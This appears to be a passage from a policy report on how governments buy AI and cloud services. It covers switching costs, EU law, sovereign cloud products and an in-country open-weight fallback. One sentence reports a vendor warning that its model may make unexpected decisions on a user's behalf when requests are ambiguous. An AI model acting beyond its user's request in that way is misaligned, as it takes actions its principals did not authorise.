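Using one supplier is simpler and usually cheaper, because the ministry trains its staff and approves the system's security only once. A second supplier gives the ministry people who know another system and a rival that will bid seriously next time. Suppose that giving a second supplier a tenth of the work costs an extra 1 million a year but lowers the cost of leaving the first from 60 to 45 million. The most the first supplier can add to its price in the last five years then falls from 12 to 9 million a year. The ministry spends 8 million over the eight-year contract and saves up to 15 million. The second supplier also protects the ministry against an order from the first supplier's government, but only if it answers to a different government.

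The ministry can also connect its applications to a model-neutral interface, a small program of its own that forwards every question to whichever model it has chosen. To change models, engineers then alter this one program instead of all 25 applications. The disadvantage is that the ministry may have to do without features that only one model has, and these matter most for agents. The ministry should own the program, because a gateway rented from its main cloud supplier would stop working if the ministry left or lost access to that cloud.

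Open formats cost little at the start. The ministry can require that its documents, logs, user permissions and instructions to the model stay in formats that other suppliers can read. Databases are harder because a supplier's own version often saves work. Suppose it saves 200,000 a year, or 1.6 million over eight years, but adds 2 million to the cost of leaving. Without a price cap, the supplier could recover the whole 2 million through higher prices, so the ministry should refuse the database. With a cap, the ministry would pay the 2 million only if it left, so the database is worth having unless the chance of leaving exceeds 80 per cent.

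Bidders will readily supply an exit plan if the tender asks for a document. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor meets whatever visible standard the buyer sets and does no more. A ministry learns more by asking each finalist to export a sample service and load it into a system built by someone else. A ministry in the EU may also have to match each purchase to one of the EU's proposed sovereignty levels. Final adoption is due in late 2027, according to Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

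### Terms for the contract

| Term | A workable version | What speaks for it | Its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | A yearly price for the described work, valid for any model that replaces the current one | Stops the supplier from turning switching costs into higher prices | A higher opening price |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months before the supplier retires a model or service | Gives time to test a replacement | No help against an order that takes effect the same day |
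| Help with transition | Agreed daily rates, and full service until the new system passes its tests | The old supplier knows the system best | Its best staff may have moved to other customers |
| Deposit of model weights | A copy held in the country by a third party, with the software and the right to run it | The service can continue if the supplier fails or withdraws | Many suppliers will refuse, and the ministry needs its own chips |
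| Audits and incident reports | The ministry's own auditor gets access, and the supplier reports failures within days | Reveals faults that the supplier has no reason to publicise | Costs money and needs expert staff |

A price cap that names a particular model has a loophole, because by the third year the supplier may sell only that model's successor, at a new price. The cap should instead apply to the work, even when a later model does it.

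A model's weights, its trained parameters, are the most valuable thing an AI company owns, so a maker of leading closed models will probably refuse to deposit them or will want a very high price. A deposit is more realistic for a smaller supplier, or for a model that a contractor has tuned for the ministry from an open-weight base. The ministry should take and keep the tuned model itself. Any deposit needs a test, because a model that nobody has tried to run may lack a licence or software it needs.

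Audit rights and easier switching work best together. In Burnat and Davidson's illustrative example, easier switching alone leaves most of the expected harm in place, and adding independent audit rights removes it. For any buyer, the auditor finds the fault, and the ability to leave gives the supplier a reason to fix it.

### The rights EU buyers already have

EU law already gives buyers some of these terms. The Data Act's rules on switching cloud providers have applied since 12 September 2025, and DLA Piper (2025) concludes that most companies renting out computing, storage or software online must follow them. A supplier can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts to move. It then has 30 days to transfer the data, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible (Linklaters, *EU*). Under the text that DATUREX reprints, the supplier must justify any delay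 within 14 working days of the request, and the customer can extend the transition once for as long as it considers appropriate. The hypothetical ministry would probably need that extension, because it plans to run both systems for six months. Afterwards it would have at least 30 days to retrieve its data, according to Hannes Snellman's copy of the contract rules.

Under the EU Data Act, suppliers may charge no more for a switch than it costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date, according to the text on EUR-Lex. They may still charge customers that use two clouds permanently for data transfers, but only at cost. Of the invented ministry's 60 million, the ban removes the 2 million transfer fee. The Act also makes suppliers open their interfaces to customers and rival providers, which could reduce the 21 million for code and integrations. The 33 million for retraining, security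 approval and parallel running stays the same.

Several exceptions affect governments in particular. The ban on charges does not cover services that are mostly custom-built for one customer and not sold widely, which ministries often ask for. None of the switching rules cover limited-time test versions, so they don't protect a ministry during a trial, when staff form their habits. Suppliers don't have to hand over anything protected as intellectual property or a trade secret, which probably includes a proprietary model that the ministry has paid to tune. Before signing, they must tell customers for custom or trial services which rules do not apply, and the tender should ask for that list.

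The strength of the central right is also unclear. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says lawyers cannot yet tell whether a customer may end a fixed-term contract early or may only demand a transfer of its data. If the second reading is right, a ministry in the second year of an eight-year contract could move its data but would still owe the remaining fees. It is also uncertain whether the rules cover resellers. A ministry can settle both points with a contract clause that allows early exit and binds both the cloud company and the reseller.

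The EU is now amending the Act. The Commission proposed lighter duties for small providers and for custom-made services. In the version that Greenberg Traurig analysed in July 2026, the main exemptions cover only contracts made on or before 12 September 2025 and leave the ban on switching charges in place. That version also lets suppliers of fixed-term contracts charge customers a proportionate penalty for leaving early. A draft committee opinion from the European Parliament (2026) warned that broad exemptions could weaken customers' right to take their data elsewhere.

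None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then reach an agreement. A ministry that signs this winter should therefore write the rights it wants into the contract instead of relying on the Act to keep them.

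### When the supplier state forbids performance

No contract can make a supplier break its own country's law. If the US government orders an American company to stop serving foreigners, the company will breach its contracts with them rather than face criminal penalties at home. Many contracts excuse a supplier from performing when a government order prevents it. Even without such a clause, a ministry would win only money, months or years later, and would still be without the service.

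The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to resist foreign demands for non-personal data that conflict with EU law, and usually to tell the customer about them. Those provisions do not cover orders to switch a service off.

A supplier's technical control can also limit a customer whose contract has generous terms. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI allows any lawful use, but OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud and controls their safety systems. Tillipman (2026) argues that the practical limits could therefore be tighter than the written restrictions Anthropic had asked for. If that can happen to the defence ministry of the supplier's own country, a small foreign buyer should not rely on contract wording alone.

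The contract can still reduce the damage by requiring the supplier to suspend only what an order covers, rather than cutting off more out of caution, and to apply for a licence on the ministry's behalf the same day. The ministry should be able to stop paying, recover prepaid fees and leave without a penalty. The supplier should also keep the ministry's account separate from those of other customers, so that it can apply a partial exemption at once instead of switching everyone off, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

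The most useful contract terms are those the supplier carries out before any cut-off. A right to receive the data at the end of the contract may be worthless on the day service stops, but a copy delivered the week before is already on the ministry's own machines. The ministry should therefore ask for regular delivery of its data, settings and tuned models throughout the contract.

### The first year

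A ministry can find out whether these terms work by using them early in the contract. In the third month, its engineers can load one of the weekly copies into a different system and check whether every record arrived. In the sixth month, they can move one small service, or run it on another model for a week, to check the estimated switching cost. The ministry would still have more than seven years of the contract left to adapt.

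An exit plan that nobody has tried is probably the most common failure. Such a plan often comes from the supplier, relies on everyone cooperating, and describes the system as it was at signing. By the second year, the ministry has added services that the plan does not cover, and the contractor's engineer who understood the logins has left. A ministry that checks the plan every year, and after every large change, will usually find these gaps while they are cheap to fix.

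Other failures go unnoticed. A trial continues past its end date because people like it. Developers adopt a convenient feature that works on only one cloud, and nobody adds it to the estimate. The deadline for giving notice passes while the responsible official is on leave, and the contract renews for three more years. One named person should keep a list of these dates and features, and should have the authority to refuse a feature that would cost more to leave than it saves.

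Staff habits can also make a product hard to remove, even if the technical work is easy. OpenAI has to give GSA data on how much agencies use ChatGPT, and the two sides will review progress after a year. A ministry can ask for the same data and track how many people use the product daily and for which tasks. If the ministry takes away a popular tool without a replacement, some staff will turn to private accounts. FedScoop cites a survey in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

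## Judging products sold as sovereign

Governments that rely on foreign cloud or AI services fear losing access, and several suppliers now sell "sovereign" products that promise to prevent this and give the government control. The label covers very different arrangements, so a ministry learns more than the label reveals by asking what the supplier, or the supplier's government, could still do to the service after the sale.

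### Three ways to run a sovereign cloud

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed these products for a Stanford University institute in July 2026 and sorted sovereign clouds by who runs them. A hyperscaler can run the cloud itself with added technical controls, a local company can run it on the hyperscaler's technology, or a government can have a system that works without any connection to the hyperscaler. The institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, though the survey is critical of what all four sell.

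Microsoft, a hyperscaler, owns and operates the machines behind its Sovereign Public Cloud, but customers can keep their encryption keys, the codes that make data readable, outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw them at any time. If a tax office did this and an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over the office's stored files, Microsoft could supply only scrambled data. The keys give less protection while an AI service is running, because the model has to read a taxpayer's question to answer it. Hyperscalers also offer confidential computing, which shields data while a program is using it, but a ministry has to check that the AI service it wants supports this.

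The keys would not keep the service running if Washington ordered Microsoft to stop. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any such order affecting Europe in court, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that the controls leave American jurisdiction in place. A lawsuit may come too late, since Anthropic took only hours to obey the order it received in June 2026.

S3NS, a French company mostly owned by the defence and technology group Thales, sells a partner-run cloud that uses Google's technology under French law. Bleu, a joint venture between Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. Both have worked towards SecNumCloud, France's highest standard for cloud security. Using a French operator is meant to put the data out of reach of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. According to Chatham House, the law lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in the United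 States to provide access to data.

AWS wholly owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries. The machines are separate from the rest of its network, and only staff who live in the EU operate them. This separation should help the service keep running if something goes wrong elsewhere. But the US government can put pressure on AWS as the owner, so the legal protection is weaker than that of S3NS or Bleu.

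Google Distributed Cloud is one example of a disconnected product. It can run in a secure local building with no link to Google's network, managed by local staff with security clearance. The Malaysian company DNeX operates systems of this kind. Because Google cannot reach these machines, an order to Google would not switch them off. Meinhardt and colleagues question whether all such systems are as isolated as sellers claim, and outsiders can rarely check because many of the contracts are classified.

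### AI factories and country partnerships

Nvidia sells governments the layer below the cloud. It can deliver some of its "AI factories" (ready-made computing centres) in as little as 90 days. A national telecoms company often hosts and runs the centre, as Telconet does in Ecuador for uses such as urban safety. Government-backed projects reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has reason to look for customers beyond the hyperscalers because they are designing their own chips.

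Because a local company runs the machines, Nvidia can't easily stop them. But the country still depends on Nvidia for more chips, and it would have to rewrite its code to use another company's. US export controls delayed the opening of Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes a similar limit in the US government's AI export programme, in which partner countries control how they configure and govern their systems but not the underlying technology.

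Smaller companies that sell sovereign AI usually have foreign suppliers too. Sovereign Australia AI relies on Nvidia's chips. Core42, part of the Emirati group G42, presents itself as the Gulf's alternative to American hyperscalers, but its chip supply depends on US government approval.

OpenAI sells countries access to its models, adapted to their languages and public services, and does not claim to offer ownership. It launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as the foreign branch of Stargate, its American data-centre project. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 partnerships under the programme in June 2026. About half involved Stargate data centres, six dealt only with education, and one, in Australia, was a separate investment in computing. Iceland gave OpenAI language data in return for access.

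A government that joins OpenAI for Countries cannot inspect or change the underlying model, even when the data centre is on its own soil. OpenAI coordinates the programme with the US government, so a country that joins may find it harder to disagree with Washington without losing access. OpenAI presents the programme as a democratic answer to Chinese AI, but the first big foreign Stargate partner was the UAE, which the research group Freedom House classifies as "not free".

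By July 2026 OpenAI had shelved Stargate UK, the data-centre project that was supposed to give Britain domestic computing capacity, although no foreign government had ordered it to. It had also stepped back from large projects in Norway and the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may be retreating from building data centres, or may want to look financially careful before it goes public. Either way, a ministry that had planned services around the British site would have had to find computing power elsewhere.

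A government can protect itself by treating an announced project as worth nothing until a contract sets out who pays, how much capacity the supplier must provide and by when, and what the supplier owes if it withdraws.

### What each product stops

The table rates the five kinds of product against five things that could go wrong. The entries are judgements based on who owns and runs a typical product, and a particular contract could change them.

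| Threat | Hyperscaler-run cloud with controls | Partner-run cloud | Disconnected cloud | Nvidia AI factory | OpenAI country partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign demand for data | Stops it for stored data if the ministry alone holds the keys | Stops the direct legal route | Stops it | Stops it if a local company runs the site | Leaves it untouched |
| Suspension order | Delays it if a court steps in quickly | Delays it until the partner needs the hyperscaler's help | Delays it until licences or parts run out | Delays it until chips or software need replacing | Leaves it untouched |
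| End to updates | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched |
| Price rise | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched, since the partner passes it on | Delays it until renewal | Delays it until the next purchase | Leaves it untouched |
| Change in the model | Leaves it untouched | Delays it if the partner decides when to install | Stops it until the ministry installs a new version | Stops it if the site runs an open-weight model | Leaves it untouched |
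| New dependence | The supplier's own tools for keys and controls | One local operator with few rivals | Special equipment and staff with clearance | Chips, networking and software from one company | A closed model and a data centre built for it |

None of the products deals with the end of updates. A partner-run or disconnected cloud would keep working after an order, but newly discovered security flaws would remain unless the operator had the code and the skill to fix them. After weeks or months, the ministry might have to switch off the system to keep attackers out. A disconnected system also receives its updates by hand, so it may already be out of date when the order arrives.

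Most of the products are better at protecting data than at keeping a service running. This suits a ministry whose main worry is espionage, such as one that holds medical records. But the benefits office could have a cloud with encryption keys and local storage that works exactly as advertised and still stops on the day of the order.

Sovereign features can lock a ministry in, so its estimate of the cost of leaving should include replacing them. If a partner runs the cloud, the ministry should also check which technology the partner can run, because a partner that has learned to run only Google's cannot move its customers to anything else.

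### How many days the premium buys

The benefits office can use its earlier figures to decide whether a sovereign cloud is worth an extra 2 million a year. A day without the service causes 2 million in harm, and the chance of a cut is 10 per cent a year.

Each day that the product can run without its supplier therefore saves an average of 200,000 a year (2 million times 10 per cent). The office gets its 2 million back if the product can run for ten days without the supplier. A product that stops on the first day saves nothing, even if it improves privacy.

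The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent yearly chance of a cut, which is probably too high for an ordinary cloud. If the chance were 1 per cent, a product that kept running through a 19-day cut would save only 380,000 a year on average. The office would then do better to buy the ordinary cloud and spend the money on protecting the model.

Suppliers seldom say how many days a service would keep running without a connection to them, but a ministry can test this before signing. It can ask the supplier to block every connection between a test copy of the service and the supplier's network for two weeks. Login systems, licence checks and monitoring tools often contact the supplier without anyone noticing, and any of them could stop the service if that contact is blocked. If a supplier refuses the test, the ministry should assume the number is zero.

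### How foreign the national projects are

Governments also describe their own AI projects as sovereign. The best count of these is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which covers projects outside the United States and China that governments have announced or started since December 2022. To be included, a project needs a documented government commitment, a real contribution such as money, land or computing time, and a stated national purpose. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data.

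The index's first edition, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's authors. About 70 per cent of the projects disclosed a foreign partner. By the August update, the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries, and the share had fallen to 63 per cent. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects, involved an American company.

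The fall from 70 to 63 per cent may not mean that countries have become more independent. CNAS found no disclosed foreign partner in roughly half of the projects added since January, but 80 per cent of new projects in the first half of 2026 were infrastructure. At least about three in ten new projects must therefore be infrastructure with no disclosed foreign partner, and almost all of these will need foreign chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a computing project outside China without American technology in the near future. Spain's planned health supercomputer, 1HealthAI, shows how a dependence can go uncounted, because its listed partners are all Spanish or from the EU and its chips are "not specified".

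CNAS counts any company whose technology a project cannot do without as a partner, even without a formal partnership. This is the right test for dependence, but CNAS records partners by the country where they are incorporated. If G42 reincorporated in the United States, its projects would gain an American partner even if they kept using the same machines. The index also gives a small language dataset the same weight as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud.

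The biggest omission from the CNAS index is contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial AI, which is how most ministries get their AI. The index therefore probably understates how much governments as a whole depend on American companies.

Some of the more independent projects do useful work. About 40 per cent of model projects now train a model from scratch, and all of these models are far behind the best. But CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one of them, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A weaker model can be the better choice if the task is narrow and the documents must stay in-house.

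### Europe's four levels

The EU wants to replace sellers' claims with a common standard. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, would grade cloud services on four levels and set the level that public bodies must buy. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces the idea to national schemes, chiefly SecNumCloud. The Commission argues that the EU needs the Act because three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

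The table takes its requirements from Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. The last column follows Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center.

| Level | What the supplier must show | Who checks | Could an American hyperscaler qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The supplier itself | Yes |
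| 2 | Independence from non-EU countries | An outside auditor | Possibly, through a cloud that an EU partner owns and runs |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | An outside auditor | Only if the Commission makes an exception for the United States |
| 4 | Control of the whole supply chain, with no outside interference | An outside auditor | No |

Every public body would have to buy services rated at least level 1. Each member state would carry out risk assessments to decide which public activities need a higher level. For the benefits office, officials would ask whether a leak or a stoppage could threaten public order. If they decided it could, they would assign the office level 2, 3 or 4, and it could buy only services that auditors had approved for that level. The Commission would publish guidance and a register of approved services, but the decision would stay with the member state,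 as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* explains. Two countries could therefore put the same kind of office at different levels.

Level 4 is for work such as defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, has said that only European companies can reach it. If auditors apply the supply-chain test to chips, an AI service that runs on Nvidia's would struggle to pass. The most sensitive offices might then have to use weaker AI, or the EU would have to allow exceptions.

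The levels apply to the cloud service, so a ministry that runs a foreign model on a level 3 service still has to judge the model itself. A high level also doesn't guarantee that a service would survive a cut-off, because a European company can meet the ownership test and still depend on American software for its updates.

### Complaints from both sides

American suppliers and their allies say the Act is expensive and unfair. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, published a study on 13 October, as EU digital ministers met in Ireland. Its cost estimate, presented in Peters (2026), *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, is six times the Commission's. Like several earlier estimates, it comes from a party with a stake in the outcome. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that several EU organisations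 support the proposal and that the critics who call it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

A better objection is that the Act tests the wrong thing. The law firm CMS argues in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* that ownership and jurisdiction are blunt measures of risk. The threat table partly supports this. A disconnected Google system in a ministry's basement could fail the ownership test and still keep running during a suspension order, while a European cloud that checks its licences with an American company every day might stop. But ownership matters more over several years, because a European owner can decide to replace the American parts and an American owner has little reason to. The Act would be stronger if auditors also measured how long a service can run without its foreign suppliers.

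The Commission replies that its criteria are open to companies from any partner country that meets them. It could recognise whole countries for level 3 if their laws gave enough assurance. But Agence Europe reports that, by the Commission's own assessment, the requirements would in practice keep out providers with a parent company outside the EU. Virkkunen said American companies would find level 3 very difficult at present because of the CLOUD Act. The United States could therefore remove the main obstacle by changing that law, though it has shown no sign of doing so.

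European critics complain that the Act leaves too many ways around it. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market. They particularly object to the "public order" threshold, which decides whether an activity needs more than the minimum. The Commission estimates that about nine-tenths of public work would need only level 1 or 2, so American technology could stay eligible for it.

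Blancato adds that hyperscalers could seek contracts in the more lenient member states. He notes that the Act has no rule requiring public bodies to buy European, because the Commission wanted to avoid American retaliation. France favours such a preference, while Germany wants a more open approach.

The part of the Act that speeds up building permits would create special zones for data centres. Connect Europe (2026) represents European telecoms operators, many of which sell cloud services. It fears that a few large companies would crowd out smaller projects in these zones. Blancato makes the same point about American hyperscalers, which already spend hundreds of billions on data centres.

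The Commission presents the Act as targeted and proportionate. Public bodies would also have to give credit in tenders for value added in the EU, and could buy jointly through the Commission, which should help smaller European providers. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) adds that the Act would encourage public bodies to use several suppliers. These measures could help at levels 1 and 2, but they leave the choice to each buyer. The critics are probably right about most routine work, though the Commission is probably right about the tenth that needs level 3 or 4.

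Parliament and the Council of member states must still agree on a text of the proposal. Members of Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technology and help its own industry grow, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November. Connect Europe welcomed the direction of Parliament's draft report but urged caution about making the rules mandatory for private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. American suppliers are offering European customers more local control and lobbying against the draft, and the advantage it gives European rivals may not survive, according to LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026).

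Some buyers have not waited for the law. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in late November that governments and regulated industries had begun to consider sovereignty when awarding cloud contracts. If an EU ministry signs an eight-year contract now, the levels will probably take effect before it ends. The ministry can require the supplier to reach whatever level the state later assigns to the service, or to pay for the move if the supplier cannot.

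## Keeping a working fallback

Every sovereign product still relies in some way on a foreign company, so a government that fears a cut-off needs a fallback, a second system ready to take over its essential work. The usual choice is an open-weight model running on machines inside the country. Supporters describe open weights as insurance because nobody abroad can switch off a copy that a ministry already holds. CEPA goes furthest, claiming that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model.

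Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend open weights, provided the government stores the weights itself and has enough computing power at home to run them. A hosted copy of an open model can disappear as quickly as a closed one.

### From a download to a service

Keeping a working fallback starts with a short list of the tasks it must cover. Suppose a government's AI systems handle 2 million requests a day, and officials decide that 300,000 of them cannot wait three weeks. Of these, 100,000 come from the tax assistant, 90,000 from translation for hospitals, police and border posts, 80,000 from the benefits office, and 30,000 from a team that sorts security alerts. Draft letters, meeting notes and the rest wait until the main system returns.

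Engineers then download the weights from the developer's own page and check the files' digital fingerprints against the published ones. Even one of the largest open-weight models fits on a portable disk. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The ministry should keep two copies in different buildings, together with the software that runs the model, the chip drivers and the licence. A lawyer should read the licence, since open weights can still come with conditions.

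Next, the ministry adapts the fallback model to its own tasks. This mostly means rewording instructions and connecting the model to the guidance and files the main system uses. Fine-tuning is optional, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs single-digit millions of dollars per model. The ministry should also test the fallback for slant and refusals with the same questions it used on its main model.

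The fallback's pass mark should depend on how much work staff can absorb. The benefits office receives 20,000 claims a day and its clerks can handle 10,000 without AI, so the fallback only needs to handle the simpler half. The office could test it on 1,000 simpler past claims and require the correct decision on at least 980. If the fallback passes one claim in ten to a clerk because of low confidence, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. After 19 days it reaches 19,000, compared with 190,000 without a fallback.

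A fallback also needs tight limits on what it may do. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At first, the ministry could let the model read records and propose changes, and have staff make them.

The fallback system also needs operators day and night. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about six people, allowing for holidays and illness, so two seats take about 12. These operators should be the ministry's own staff or work for a domestic contractor, because engineers employed by the main supplier may have to stop work on the day a suspension order takes effect.

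### How many machines

The number of machines needed depends on the busiest hour. If that hour brings 15 per cent of the day's 300,000 requests, the machines must handle 45,000 requests, or 12.5 a second. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per request, including its reasoning, they must produce 12,500 tokens a second. If the day's requests were spread evenly over 24 hours, they would need to produce only about 3,500.

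Accelerators are the chips that do this work. The calculation assumes each one produces 250 tokens a second on a mid-sized open model, while also processing about 4,000 tokens of guidance and files per request. The true rate could easily be half or double that, depending on the model, chip and software. Before it orders anything, a ministry should measure the rate by renting one server and sending it real requests, which takes a few days.

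At 250 tokens a second per accelerator, handling the busiest hour takes 50 accelerators. Adding a quarter for breakdowns and rounding up to whole servers of eight brings the total to 64.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per accelerator, and needs 130–180 megawatts of power, or up to 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. A small buyer should plan on the higher figures.

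| Item | Basis | Cost per year, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 64 at $50,000, spread over four years | 0.8 |
| Electricity | 115 kilowatts all year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | 0.2 |
| Hosting | Space, cooling, network and guards | 0.3 |
| Operators | 12 people at $100,000 | 1.2 |
| Testing, tuning and rehearsals | Assumed | 0.5 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

Staff and testing account for more than half the cost of a fallback, so buying the machines alone is not enough. In normal times, the machines can draft letters or translate archives, which keeps the operators in practice. That work stops when essential services need the capacity.

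| Change to the assumptions | Accelerators | Cost per year, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 3.0 |
| Each accelerator produces half as many tokens | 128 | 4.0 |
| Two sites, each able to carry the full load | 128 | 4.3 |
| One request in ten becomes an agent's task of 20 steps | 184 | 4.9 |
| All three changes together | 736 | 13.8 |

The basic version costs $12 million over four years, and the most demanding one about $55 million. The basic version is at the bottom of Woodward and Rogoyski's range of tens to low hundreds of millions for domestic machines because it covers only 300,000 requests a day. They also budget tens of millions a year for national testing and talent, more than this whole fallback costs, so a ministry should check whether its country already pays for people it can borrow.

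The largest models would cost more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely connected accelerators for Kimi K3, so a single failure could take the ministry below that number. A model that size will probably also produce fewer tokens per chip. A smaller model such as Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026, may serve better. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time.

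### Rehearsing the switch

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to regularly test switching to the fallback for security-critical work. The schedule below is one way to do this, with suggested pass marks.

| Rehearsal | How often | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample test | Every night | The fallback answers 200 stored requests | At least 190 acceptable answers |
| One service | Every month | One essential service runs on the fallback for a working day | Switched within an hour, with quality above its own pass mark |
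| Full switch | Twice a year | All essential services move in the busiest hour, with every connection to the main supplier blocked | Running within four hours, with no lost records |
| Cold start | Once a year | Staff who did not build the system rebuild it from the stored copies | Working within three days |

The time limits for switching to a fallback should depend on how much harm a delay causes. The benefits office loses 2 million a day without its system, so a four-hour switch costs it about 330,000. An emergency call centre would need a limit of minutes.

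Like the two-week test of a sovereign product, the full switch blocks the main supplier's connections, because the model may work while the login system or document search still depends on the supplier.

Staff should also practise switching back, because someone has to merge the decisions and records they created on the fallback that the main system lacks. The ministry should name an official who can order the switch to the fallback without waiting for a minister, and a deputy to cover absences. If a rehearsal fails, the ministry should plan as though it had no fallback until a repeat succeeds.

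### How good the fallback can be

The most useful public evidence concerns cyberattacks, where small differences in ability matter a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the other, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working attacks.

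| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser flaws that gave the model the power to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the previous month, which reached step 11 on average.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 therefore does not mean that Kimi K3 did half the work, and the gap is probably wider than the averages suggest. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

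The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the table overstates the help an ordinary customer would get. The simulated network also had no defenders, so an attack that succeeded there might fail against a well-run ministry.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much more reliably than GLM-5.2, but it had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

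Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models. Closed models have kept improving since July.

It hardly matters if a tax assistant's model is several months behind the best one. The plumber's question about her van doesn't get harder when a better model comes out, and the ministry was probably content with a model of that quality last year. The same goes for translation, summaries, sorting documents and simple claims, where a person or a short program can check the result. Woodward and Rogoyski add several defensive tasks, including sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which software to patch first.

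A weaker model is not enough for cyber defence, where the attacker may have a stronger one, and it may not be enough for long agent tasks, where small differences in reliability compound over many steps. For both, the better fallback is a second closed model from a different supplier, with the open-weight model as a last resort. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this combination in general, preferably with the two suppliers under different governments.

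### What the fallback depends on

The accelerators come from abroad, but they would keep working after an export ban. If 5 per cent of the remaining accelerators failed each year and the ministry could replace none of them, it would have 52 of the original 64 after four years, still enough for the busiest hour. The spare quarter therefore protects against a ban as well as ordinary breakdowns.

Buying the machines may be harder than keeping them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian ministry will probably need a licence for its 64 accelerators. Governments that can still buy freely have a reason to buy soon.

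Chinese chips are an alternative for running models. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) put Huawei's accelerators about two generations behind the leading ones. A ministry could make up for slower chips by buying more of them, if Huawei had enough to sell and the US government did not object.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and other governments may not get future versions. On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would therefore apply to models that a ministry abroad could keep running itself, but not to online services that Beijing could cut off overnight.

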